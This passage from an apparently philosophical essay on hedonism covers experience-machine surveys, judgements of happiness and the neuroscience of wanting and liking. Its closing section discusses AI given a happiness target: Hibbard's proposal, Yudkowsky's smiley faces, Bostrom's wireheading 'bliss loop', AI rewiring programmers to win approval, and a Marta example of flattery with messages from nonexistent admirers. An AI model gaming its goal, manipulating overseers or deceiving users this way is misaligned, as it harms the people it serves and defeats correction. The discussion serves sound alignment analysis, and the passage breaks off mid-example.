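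De Brigard gave the scenario to 72 American undergraduates who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had never studied philosophy. He told a third of them nothing about their real lives, and 54 per cent of these chose reality. He told another third that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and three of the 24 (13 per cent) chose reality. He told the rest that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and half chose reality.

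The answers about Monaco are the most surprising. The artist's life is real and presumably very pleasant, so people who care about reality and people who care only about pleasure both have a reason to leave, yet half stayed. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In a follow-up, he warned students that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59 per cent stayed.

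His groups were small, and the difference between 54 and 50 per cent amounts to one student. He also never put Nozick's original offer to similar students, so we cannot tell how much the reversal changed their answers. If people do favour whatever life they have, the reversed scenario is biased too, but towards the machine.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tested Nozick's original offer. In 2012 he handed out survey sheets, each describing one of seven scenarios, in two philosophy and two marketing classes for first-year students. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's scenario, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. The answers of philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly.

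Weijers also asked for reasons. About a third of those who refused had rejected some part of the story, for example by doubting that the machine would work as described. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Another 9 per cent said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which is a hedonist's reason. A further 10 per cent found the machine scary or unnatural, which Weijers put down to overactive imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly objects that Nozick himself refused the machine partly because it was artificial, so not all of these students had misunderstood.

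Weijers then rewrote the offer in stages. A clearer version, still about the respondent's own life, raised the share choosing the machine by 16 points, from 16 per cent. Asking respondents to choose for a stranger raised it by 12 points, and removing the stranger's status quo raised it by another 12.

In the final version, the stranger, Boris, has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asked which choice would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and assuming that the machine worked perfectly. About 55 per cent of 77 students chose the machine.

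In an earlier version, people in the machine still made their own decisions, whereas in this one they only feel as if they do. Just over 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine in the earlier version. The difference between the two results is small and they come from separate groups, so it doesn't show that autonomy matters much to people. But Weijers was right to remove the ambiguity, because someone who makes real decisions in a simulated world keeps part of what Nozick thought the machine would take away.

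### Family and friends

People who refuse the machine also keep their family and friends. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students may likewise have chosen to stay in the machine because leaving would have meant losing every relationship they had. He gave a similar scenario to a more varied group from two countries, stressing that they would have to start life anew if they left, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

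In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 Americans recruited online whether they would accept a permanent place in a machine that was vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness. It would contain enhanced copies of their favourite people but nobody real. He told them to ignore the effect on their families, and 42 per cent accepted. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and could never be contacted again. In this group, 68 per cent accepted.

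Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, since the share of people who refused fell from 58 to 32 per cent. But that share doesn't measure how much each person values reality. It could halve if many people had been close to undecided and everyone found reality slightly less attractive without their families. A world without family and friends is also lonelier, so it offers less pleasure as well as fewer real relationships.

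Weijers also looked for traits that predicted people's answers. Those who accepted the first offer tended to be more interested in virtual reality and to have felt more depressed during the past week. He tested many traits without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression makes sense, since a miserable person has less pleasure to give up.

### A pill instead of a machine

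In a survey by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29 per cent accepted the experience machine and 53 per cent accepted a pill that produces pleasant experiences. The pill may have frightened people less because it is more familiar than a tank and taking it is less drastic.

It also changed the question, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone who takes the pill still sees the world as it is. She knows that her friend did not get the post but feels marvellous anyway, so her feelings may no longer suit what is happening to her. Her pleasure is more like the pleasure from the electrode than the joy at the mistaken message. The survey suggests that people object less to pleasure that is unrelated to the facts than to pleasure that comes with a false picture of them. But because it compared a pill with a science-fiction device, the difference in technology could also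 explain the result.

### Whether philosophers do better

In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether trained philosophers keep to the terms of a thought experiment better than laypeople do, by giving both groups several versions of Nozick's experience machine. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent from one version to another. By his count, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or resisted the story, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople. One participant wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although Nozick had stipulated that nobody outside would need us.

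Löhr admits that his method of sorting people's reasons is crude, and it may be unfair to people who thought clearly but wrote carelessly. Still, his results give little support for disregarding students' judgements and relying on experts instead. Philosophers may also be biased, since for decades they have read in textbooks that nobody should plug into the experience machine.

### Refusing without valuing reality

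These findings suggest at least three ways someone could refuse the machine even if only pleasure makes her life go well. Suppose a woman can expect 70 units of pleasure from the rest of her real life and 100 from the machine.

The first is a preference for the familiar. Economists and psychologists have often found that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. If the woman counts each unit she gives up as two, her present 70 count as 140, and she turns down the 100 in the machine. If she started in the machine, she would also turn down 150 units in Monaco, because her present 100 would count as 200. So this preference could explain both why people stay out of Nozick's machine and why half of De Brigard's students stayed in theirs.

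She may also doubt the offer. If she suspects a one in ten chance that the machine will go wrong and leave her with 300 units of displeasure, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, which is less than 70. Such doubt would be sensible about any real machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to status quo bias as an explanation for why people refuse.

Finally, someone who refuses the machine may be thinking of other people. A mother might believe that the machine would be better for her and still refuse it because her children would lose her. Her refusal would show that she cares about more than her own well-being, but not that her well-being depends on more than pleasure. The surveys usually tell people to ignore their families, but the philosopher could not ignore his or her husband and son despite the same instruction.

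The wish to keep one's own family and friends is harder to classify. Smith considers it a reasonable attachment to something valuable, not a bias. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, suggests the classification may depend on whether people want the relationships themselves or only the experience of having them. He imagines that everyone else on earth has disappeared, and expects most people would choose a simulation of their loved ones over familiar places without them. But he gives no survey results for this case, and people might accept the copies as a consolation while still thinking them far inferior to the originals.

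Smith's explanation does little to help a hedonist. The machine can simulate a sister who is just as funny and affectionate as the real one. If a man would still lose something important by leaving his real sister, then how well his life goes depends on more than how it feels. Even if we concluded that people matter more than reality in general, the point against hedonism would remain.

### What is left when the biases are gone

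Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's experience machine. If he is right, that weakens Nozick's evidence but doesn't support the opposite view. After comparing his scenarios, Weijers concludes only that the best one gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which well-being depends solely on how experience feels.

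The percentages are easier to compare side by side.

| Survey | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or return to an undescribed life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or return to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or return to Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | A stranger's choice, with far more pleasure in the machine | 55% |
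| Weijers | A more enjoyable machine, with family still outside | 42% |
| Weijers | The same machine, with family out of reach either way | 68% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill | 53% |

*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson 2018) reports that hedonists have taken such results to show that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism. But about 45 per cent of respondents did not choose the machine for Boris, even though he has no single status quo to protect, his family is not a factor, and the machine is far more enjoyable. If only pleasure counted, and the biases had really gone, nearly everyone should have chosen it for him. Either some bias remains, or a large minority think that reality is worth giving up a lot of pleasure for.

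Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the majority who chose the machine may value both reality and pleasure, but pleasure more. Suppose that Boris would have 20 units of pleasure a week in the machine, all of it false, and 10 in reality. Someone who counts a false pleasure as worth 0.6 of an equal true one would value the machine at 12 and reality at 10, so she would recommend the machine even though she thinks true pleasures are worth much more. Only someone who counts false pleasures at less than half would recommend reality. Weijers did not say exactly how much more Boris would enjoy the machine, so we cannot tell from people's choices how much they discount false pleasures.

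Cosker-Rowland also cites De Brigard's finding that many more students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco. This shows that pleasure influenced their choices, but a hedonist would expect the same. To learn whether reality itself matters to people, we need to keep the pleasure equal.

Cosker-Rowland put the revised story to 81 people recruited online. In it, Boris will be equally happy whether he chooses real life or the machine, and half of his best experiences so far have been real. Seventy-three people said he should choose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

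The survey had no option for saying that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this omission severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, because respondents had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most said something about reality mattering in itself. The study's main weakness is that, once again, choosing reality required no sacrifice. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest another distortion, which is that someone living a real life can do some good in the world, and we may mistake this moral advantage for a benefit to that person.

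Weijers and Nicholls proposed having people compare less pleasure in reality with more in the machine. This comparison would avoid both problems if researchers also told people that Boris does equal good in each life. If most people still preferred 6 units of pleasure in reality to 10 in the machine, the free bonus could not explain their preference. A hedonist would then find it hard to say that hardly anyone believes reality matters, though the people who believe it might all be wrong.

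### Whether people call a bad person happy

The surveys about the word "happy" began with a different puzzle. Psychologists usually define happiness by how people feel and how satisfied they are, but in everyday speech we sometimes say that a person who feels fine is not *really* happy.

In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* (2011), Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe described a woman called Maria who enjoys her days and feels great when she reflects on her life. Some readers learned that she was a devoted mother, and others that she ran from party to party in pursuit of celebrities and neglected her old friends. Although Maria felt equally good in both stories, readers were more willing to call the mother happy. When Maria felt bad instead, the kind of life she led made little difference to whether people called her unhappy.

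In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips and other colleagues examined alternative explanations for such judgements, including that people assumed the party-goer was secretly miserable. They found that moral judgements affected whether people called someone happy even when differences in the feelings people ascribed to that person could not account for it. A belief that bad people get what they deserve did not explain the effect either. Academic researchers showed the same effect, including some who study happiness. *The Good in Happiness* (2014), by Phillips, Sven Nyholm and Matthew Liao, also argues that the ordinary concept of happiness is partly evaluative.

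The effect does not seem to be limited to American adults. Fan Yang, Joshua Knobe and Yarrow Dunham (2021), in *Happiness Is From the Soul*, report that children as young as four considered bad characters less happy than good ones who felt equally positive. Chinese speakers responded similarly with two different words for "happy", although one describes mood much more than the other.

In *Happiness and Well-Being: Is It All in Your Head?* (2024), Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron varied the states of mind and outward circumstances of the people being judged, and compared several expressions, including "happy", "doing well" and "good life". States of mind had far more influence than outward circumstances on judgements using every expression. For about two thirds of participants, outward circumstances made no difference to whether someone was "happy", but they made more difference to whether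 someone was "doing well" or had a "good life".

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. An average can fall because a minority of people changed their answers a lot, so moral judgement could affect the average without affecting how most people use "happy". Outward circumstances also include much besides morality. A man with an unfaithful wife has done nothing wrong, and people might call him happy but hesitate to say the same of a cheerful murderer.

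Even if everyone agreed that a bad person cannot be happy, this would not show that pleasure does such a person no good. If people refused to call a race won by doping a "victory", we would learn how they use the word, but not whether the runner enjoyed herself or was better off for winning. One person might say that Ted Bundy was never truly happy, but that enjoying his evenings made them better for him. Another might call him perfectly happy and think his happiness was worthless. They disagree both about whether to call him happy and about the value of what he felt, and researchers who asked only whether he was happy would record only the first disagreement.

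Kneer and Haybron's questions about "doing well" come closer to measuring well-being. Their results suggest that ordinary people think how well a life goes depends mostly, but not quite entirely, on the person's mental states, which agrees with the surveys about Boris. The phrase "good life" is less clear because it can also mean a morally good life. To find out whether people think malicious pleasure benefits the person who feels it, researchers would have to ask how much better off an hour of gloating made the man with the injured rival, and whether he would have been better off asleep.

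People who withhold the word "happy" from the party-goer but readily call her "unhappy" when she feels bad are treating happiness and misery unequally. This recalls the trouble that Sumner and others had in discounting happiness without also discounting misery. People may think that happiness must meet a standard while misery need not. But they may only be following a convention about praise, since calling someone "happy" is often a way to congratulate her, and calling her "unhappy" is not.

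## Whether good and bad happiness differ in the brain or in psychological measures

People's judgements about Maria or Boris are judgements about someone else's happiness. Researchers can also look for a difference between good and bad happiness by studying the happy person. If the bliss of a drug were a different state from the joy of a friendship, critics would have firmer evidence than their own reactions. Neuroscientists have found one relevant difference, between enjoying a thing and being driven to get it.

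### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The psychologist Kent Berridge agreed until his experiments on rats changed his mind. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, explain that he judged the rats' enjoyment by their faces. Human infants, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats without dopamine still licked their lips at sweet tastes, which suggested that dopamine did not produce the pleasure.

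Drugs that block dopamine did not change how rats licked their lips at a sweet taste. Berridge and his colleagues then used a poison to remove 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine from the parts of the brain that deal with reward. These rats never ate, drank or pursued anything of their own accord, yet they licked their lips as usual when a sweet solution was put in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste and would then gape at it, so the licking was not just a fixed reflex. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued and ate more food but did not show more signs of enjoying it.

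Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking". He uses "wanting" to mean a pull towards a reward, often set off by a sight or smell associated with it, rather than a considered desire. A person may be unaware of this pull.

Rats can't report whether they enjoy sugar, so the evidence from people is important. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings.

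"Liking" seems to depend on much smaller areas, which researchers call hedonic hotspots. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes a hotspot of about a cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. An opioid drug injected there tripled the rats' "liking" reactions to sugar. Injections elsewhere in the same part of the nucleus accumbens did not increase "liking", but at all the sites, injections made the rats eat at least twice as much as before. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that intense pleasures may be rarer than intense desires because the brain systems for "liking" are so much smaller and more fragile than those for desire.

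### Addiction by the hedonist's standard

Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of susceptible people overreact to anything associated with the drug, and that this can last for years after they stop using it. They "want" the drug more and more, even though they may like it no more than before, or less.

In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were choosing equally between them, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

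Suppose a man's first evenings with a drug each give him 8 units of pleasure, followed by 2 units of displeasure the next day. Three years later, each evening gives him 3 units of pleasure and 7 of displeasure, but he will cross the city at night to get the drug. A quantitative hedonist would say that the value of each evening has fallen from +6 to −4. She can condemn the later evenings without claiming that drug pleasure is an inferior kind, because they give him so little of it and more displeasure. Silverstein's imaginary cigarettes, which people craved but did not enjoy, are therefore less far-fetched than they sounded. The cocaine users are another reason not to follow Mill in treating experienced people's choices as a reliable sign of what they enjoy.

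Other researchers think that addicts take drugs mainly to escape the misery of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge reply that many people relapse long after withdrawal, and that cocaine can be addictive although its withdrawal is often mild. The hedonist need not choose between these theories, since the drug may bring more displeasure than pleasure on either one. But her objection applies only to some drug use. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and evidence that some people with alcohol problems still enjoy drinking. When a drug is blissful and does no later harm, the difference between "wanting" and "liking" gives no reason to object to it.

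### One system for many pleasures

Pleasures with very different objects seem to use some of the same parts of the brain. In 2001 Anne Blood and Robert Zatorre scanned musicians listening to music that gave them chills, and found changes in areas that also respond to food and drugs, including the ventral striatum. In 2009 Hidehiko Takahashi and colleagues had volunteers read about misfortunes that happened to someone they envied. The more pleasure the volunteers reported, the more active their ventral striatum was. So malicious pleasure probably doesn't have a separate part of the brain devoted to it.

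These pleasures may still differ in the brain. A scanner measures changes in blood flow across patches of tissue that contain huge numbers of cells, and neighbouring cells may have different functions. In the rat's nucleus accumbens, the spot that increases "liking" is right beside areas that increase only eating. Activity in the region therefore doesn't show that someone is feeling pleasure, let alone the same kind of pleasure as a person listening to Bach. In the hotspot experiments, researchers could distinguish "liking" from increased eating by observing reactions to tastes, such as lip-licking, but there is no equivalent reaction to friendship or music.

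### Electrodes in rats and people

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, put electrodes into rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on a brief current. With an electrode in the right place, a rat would press the lever hundreds of times an hour. *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), a review of the next 25 years of research, notes that animals, including people, sometimes stimulate themselves to exhaustion. The rats may have "wanted" the current without enjoying it much, although many people concluded that Olds and Milner had found the brain's pleasure centre.

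In the early 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath let two patients stimulate their own brains, and *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* reports that patients will do this at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Other patients have clearly enjoyed stimulation. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who smiled and felt euphoric when surgeons stimulated the region of the nucleus accumbens.

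The best-known case of compulsive self-stimulation is a 48-year-old American woman whose doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, to relieve chronic pain. The current also gave her erotic sensations, according to Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues' *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986), which is quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She kept the current at three quarters of its maximum, with bursts at full power, although it disturbed her heartbeat and never brought her to orgasm. At her worst she did this all day, neglected her family and stopped washing. She developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but soon demanded it back. In the last two years she had frequent anxiety attacks and was almost completely inactive.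 Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

Explaining what went wrong here doesn't require a special theory of bad happiness. The woman suffered a great deal, and Sumner could add that she did not endorse her pleasure, since she asked other people to keep her from it.

A more revealing case is that of a 33-year-old German man with severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes his case, which the neurologist Matthis Synofzik published in 2012 with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins. While adjusting the stimulator, Synofzik asked the man to rate how he felt from 1 to 10.

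| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, at which the man felt roughly normal. The next day he said that he felt fine but would like to be "a little happier" for the next few weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that people should leave room for natural changes of mood so that they can experience good events as good. The article argued that doctors need not go beyond an established therapeutic level just because a patient asks, just as patients don't set their own pacemakers. It said that raising someone's happiness with a current is not necessarily unethical, but that there was too little evidence that it would benefit this patient to justify the cost. He went home with the setting at 3 volts and eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

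A hedonist could accept some of these reasons. Raising the voltage one volt above the best setting had brought back most of the man's anxiety, and nobody knew how weeks of euphoria would affect him. But the remark about good events involves more than how good he feels. If he felt a constant 10 and his sister passed her exams, his mood could not rise, yet by his own rating he would have lost nothing. Anyone who thinks this is a pity must believe that feelings should respond to what happens, as the rule about tracking required.

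Stimulation does not always produce feelings so detached from life. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats severe depression by stimulating a different area, which is overactive in depressed people. Her first patient, in 2003, suddenly felt very calm, and compared the feeling to seeing the first shoots after a long winter. The calm vanished when the current stopped. Mayberg says she removes something that was bothering her patients rather than giving them happiness. Although their improvement also depends on electrical stimulation, it seems more like that of the man whose antidepressant let him enjoy his sister's success than like the euphoria at 4 volts.

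### Pleasant lives and meaningful lives

Many psychologists look for the difference in questionnaires instead. They distinguish hedonic well-being, which means feeling good and being satisfied with one's life, from eudaimonic well-being, named after Aristotle's word for living well. Eudaimonic well-being includes purpose, personal growth and good relationships, though definitions vary so much that reviewers have counted at least 63 elements.

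People who score high on one type of well-being usually score high on others. In *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025) review studies in which the correlations between types ranged from 0.62 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the largest of these samples, of 7,617 people, the types were also related similarly to other aspects of people's lives. Disabato and colleagues therefore propose a single general factor of well-being, comparable to general intelligence, with more specific kinds beneath it. *The structure of well-being*, which covers more than 21,500 people, also finds one general factor above six narrower ones.

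Other results are more mixed. Disabato and colleagues report that correlations fall to between 0.30 and 0.60 when the statistical method lets each question count towards several types of well-being. Baselmans and Bartels (2018), in *A genetic perspective on the relationship between eudaimonic –and hedonic well-being*, found a correlation of 0.53 between hedonic and eudaimonic well-being, but 0.78 between the genetic influences on them. *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* finds that the questions fall into two groups, much as the traditional distinction predicts. Most of the evidence for a general factor comes from rich Western countries. *Validity of the Mental Health Continuum*, a recent study of Setswana speakers in South Africa, found that four related factors described their answers better than one.

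The difference may be easier to see within one person's week. *The dual-continua model of mental health in daily life*, another recent study, reports that momentary distress had a stronger negative correlation with hedonic well-being (−0.60) than with eudaimonic well-being (−0.37). For example, a father up at three in the morning with a sick baby may feel awful without doubting that what he is doing is worthwhile.

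So the two are probably distinct but closely related, and we can learn little from even a high correlation about exceptions such as a cheerful idler or a miserable reformer, who are the people philosophers argue about. The questionnaires also don't measure whether someone's sense of purpose is justified. A torturer who believes in his cause may report that his life has direction and that he contributes to society. He would get a high eudaimonic score, though Aristotle would not have said that the torturer was living well.

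### The claim about genes

*A functional genomic perspective on human well-being* (Fredrickson, Grewen and colleagues, 2013) briefly seemed to show that the two kinds of happiness are linked to different patterns of gene activity. The study took blood from 80 healthy adults and measured the activity of genes that respond to stress. In people with high hedonic well-being, genes that promote inflammation were more active and genes that fight viruses were less active. People with high eudaimonic well-being showed the opposite, healthier pattern. UNC-Chapel Hill announced that happiness from "a noble purpose" might benefit people's cells, while "simple self-gratification" might harm them.

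Reanalysis undermined the result. In *More Questions than Answers*, Brown, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) recall their earlier finding that the statistical method produced significant results for almost any way of dividing the questionnaire in two, and nearly as often when they replaced people's answers with random numbers. Correcting a coding error in the data also reduced the apparent effect of hedonic well-being on the stress-related genes from +8.0 to +3.6 per cent. Brown and colleagues then reran the analysis repeatedly, leaving out a different participant each time. Leaving out one man, who had given the most extreme possible answer to every question, changed the effect of hedonic well-being from +3.6 to −8.8 per cent and that of eudaimonic well-being from −7.3 to +5.3 per cent, so without him the original conclusion would presumably have been that pleasure was the healthy kind of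 happiness.

Fredrickson's team had meanwhile tested 122 more people and analyzed the results with a new statistical model. They reported in *Psychological Well-Being and the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity* that eudaimonic well-being was associated with the healthier pattern of gene expression, and that hedonic well-being had no consistent effect of its own. But when Brown and colleagues applied the new model to the original participants, only hedonic well-being had a significant effect.

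Even a solid result would have counted against shallow happiness only as a hangover counts against drinking.

### From a difference in the brain to a difference in value

Even if better scanners detected different cells active in gloating and in joy, that difference alone would not show that gloating is bad. The pleasures of chess and swimming presumably differ somewhere in the brain too, and nobody infers that one of them is bad. We could treat the cells active in gloating as a sign of bad happiness only if we had already decided, on other grounds, that gloating was bad. We might then use a scanner to recognise such happiness, but not to explain what is wrong with it.

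Finding no difference would not settle the matter either. Someone who thinks happiness must rest on what is real could still think so if the brains of the two women with their messages were identical. The gloating man's brain must differ somewhere from theirs, but a scan cannot show whether the thought of the broken leg is part of his pleasure or only its cause.

The findings are most useful to hedonists, who need to know how much pleasure a state contains. Researchers could also use them to test some factual claims by critics of bad happiness. Schopenhauer, for example, thought that cruel people were inwardly wretched. If researchers learned to measure enjoyment directly and found that a cheerful sadist enjoyed cruelty as much as other people enjoy gardening, Schopenhauer would be wrong about him. Playford, who thinks the sadist's capacity for pleasure is malfunctioning, would not have to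 change his mind, because he doesn't deny that the sadist enjoys himself.

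## What an AI told to make people happy would aim at

If researchers learned to measure enjoyment reliably, somebody could give an AI the job of increasing it. Writers on AI have argued for more than twenty years about what a very powerful system would do if given that job. The answer depends partly on the system's welfare target, meaning the description or measure of people's well-being that its makers tell or train it to promote.

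### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002) that laws could not control machines far more intelligent than people, because every set of laws contains ambiguities that only an intelligent judge can resolve. He wanted to give the machines suitable emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more powerful machines, so that people's happiness would reinforce whatever a machine had just done and their unhappiness would discourage it.

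Hibbard anticipated some of the dangers. His machines would balance immediate gratification against long-term happiness. They would care about each person as a mother cares about each of her children, rather than aim at average happiness, which a machine could raise by killing unhappy people. He also wrote, on a slide from his talk *What is This Thing Called Love?*, that they should leave us alone when we want them to.

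Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, thought the proposal would be disastrous. In a May 2003 message, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in his reply, he objected that "euphoride", apparently a drug, or quintillions of tiny mannequins would meet Hibbard's target. He argued that the machine would appear to work until it was powerful enough to make them. In later versions of the objection, the machine fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

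Hibbard answered in 2006 that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than we do, and that no smiley face would fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular algorithm. Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that the machine is the code, so it cannot look over the code and refuse instructions that seem foolish.

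His essay *Magical Categories* explains why better vision wouldn't help. Suppose the training examples are three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. A rule that counts microscopic smiley faces as smiles fits all of these examples, and so does a rule that doesn't. The machine can distinguish a microscopic face from a human one, but it can't learn from these examples whether the difference matters. We exclude the microscopic face because we know what we wanted the category for.

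This shows that the examples leave the choice open, not that a machine will choose badly. Hibbard later made this point himself in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), saying that people learn what others value through long, close contact and that much more intelligent machines should be able to do so too. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen argues that language models have already absorbed many human values from enormous amounts of human writing, without anyone having to spell them out.

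But a machine may understand happiness perfectly and still aim at something else. Yudkowsky points out that even a machine with exactly our concept of a smile could succeed at producing smiles by wiring people's faces into permanent ones. In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then manufacture things that agreed with it.

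### Missing happiness and producing the wrong kind

Yudkowsky's mannequins and his euphoride are different kinds of failure. Since a mannequin feels nothing, a hedonist would object to a galaxy of them as strongly as anyone. The machine has produced a sign of happiness instead of happiness itself. Heylighen connects such failures with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target, as when teachers prepare pupils for a test instead of helping them understand the subject. Companies that train chatbots to earn high ratings from users face the same problem.

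Euphoride, on the other hand, might make people very happy. Whether that would be a failure depends on whether something is wrong with happiness from a drug, so this is the only case where the philosophical dispute affects what the machine should do.

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summarises a series of examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine told to make us smile paralyses our faces. If its makers forbid it to interfere with our facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make us happy instead, it puts electrodes in our pleasure centres and leaves us in a permanent "bliss loop". Each machine does what it was told, but only the last produces any happiness. Better wording wouldn't solve the problem, because no programming language contains a term for happiness, as Bostrom (2014) notes in *Superintelligence*.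 The programmer must eventually define it using mathematical operations and the contents of a computer's memory.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a "Golem Genie", which has enormous power and enforces whatever moral theory we give it completely literally. If we tell it to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. If we specify *human* pleasure, it may alter our brains so that we feel the greatest possible pleasure while lying on the ground.

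They also consider a machine that defines pleasure as any reward signal, including activity in the brain's dopamine system. Berridge's experiments suggest that this machine would fail in the first way, because dopamine produces "wanting" rather than "liking". People on the "dopamine drip" described in popular articles about AI might crave something all day without enjoying anything, and hedonists would not consider that a good life.

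Muehlhauser and Helm infer from our dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value. That may be true, but a universe of tiny minds is poor evidence, because it also contains no people. Someone might think endless bliss would be very good for a person and still object to replacing that person with tiny minds.

Yudkowsky discusses a simpler case in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would one day provide the joy of scientific discovery, and that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. He also cares whether people achieve things by their own efforts or an unseen puppet master arranges the outcome. A rule that discounts false pleasures would not address this second concern. If a machine secretly arranged for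 a scientist to find the right answer, her discovery would be real, and her pleasure in it would not be false unless she was also pleased to have managed it alone.

### Whether the machine would know better

Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that these stories contradict themselves. They describe a machine so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it concludes that being kind to people means doing something violently against their will. Such a machine would know that its reasoning could go wrong, and its makers' protests would be good evidence that it had. He argues that the machine could ignore those protests only if it treated its own conclusions as infallible. He recommends that part of the program check the machine's plans against what its makers say they intended.

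Yudkowsky had also considered checks of this kind, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers would rewire them first. If the machine may not act until the programmers have agreed, with their brains as they now are, then rewiring them breaks the rule. But if the machine is told to maximise their approval, rewiring them is an efficient way to get it. Loosemore is right that a good check could prevent the disaster, but somebody has to build it. Intelligence alone is no substitute, since a machine could understand what its programmers meant and still not do it, just as a lawyer who exploits a loophole usually knows exactly what the legislators meant.

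Loosemore's argument is also weaker against bliss than against smiley faces. Programmers who ask for happiness obviously don't mean pictures of it. But if they object to electrodes, that isn't evidence that electrodes produce less pleasure. Loosemore says we would question the sanity of anyone who proposed to rewire us to be happiest sitting in bottles. A quantitative hedonist could seriously and consistently propose nearly that, provided the bliss lasted and had no bad effects, so a machine that consulted philosophers would find that they disagreed.

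### Three policies for Marta

Suppose Marta is a retired bus driver who wants to play the cello well. An AI system could make her euphoric by stimulating her brain directly, which writers on AI call wireheading. It could flatter her about her playing and send her messages from admirers who don't exist. Or it could help her practise, so that she slowly improves.

The numbers here are invented. Stimulation gives Marta 100 units of pleasure a week, flattery 60, and help with practising 30, after subtracting her frustration. Of the 60 units from flattery, 50 come from her false belief that she plays well and is admired, and 10 come from the sound of the cello. The policies have no other effects.

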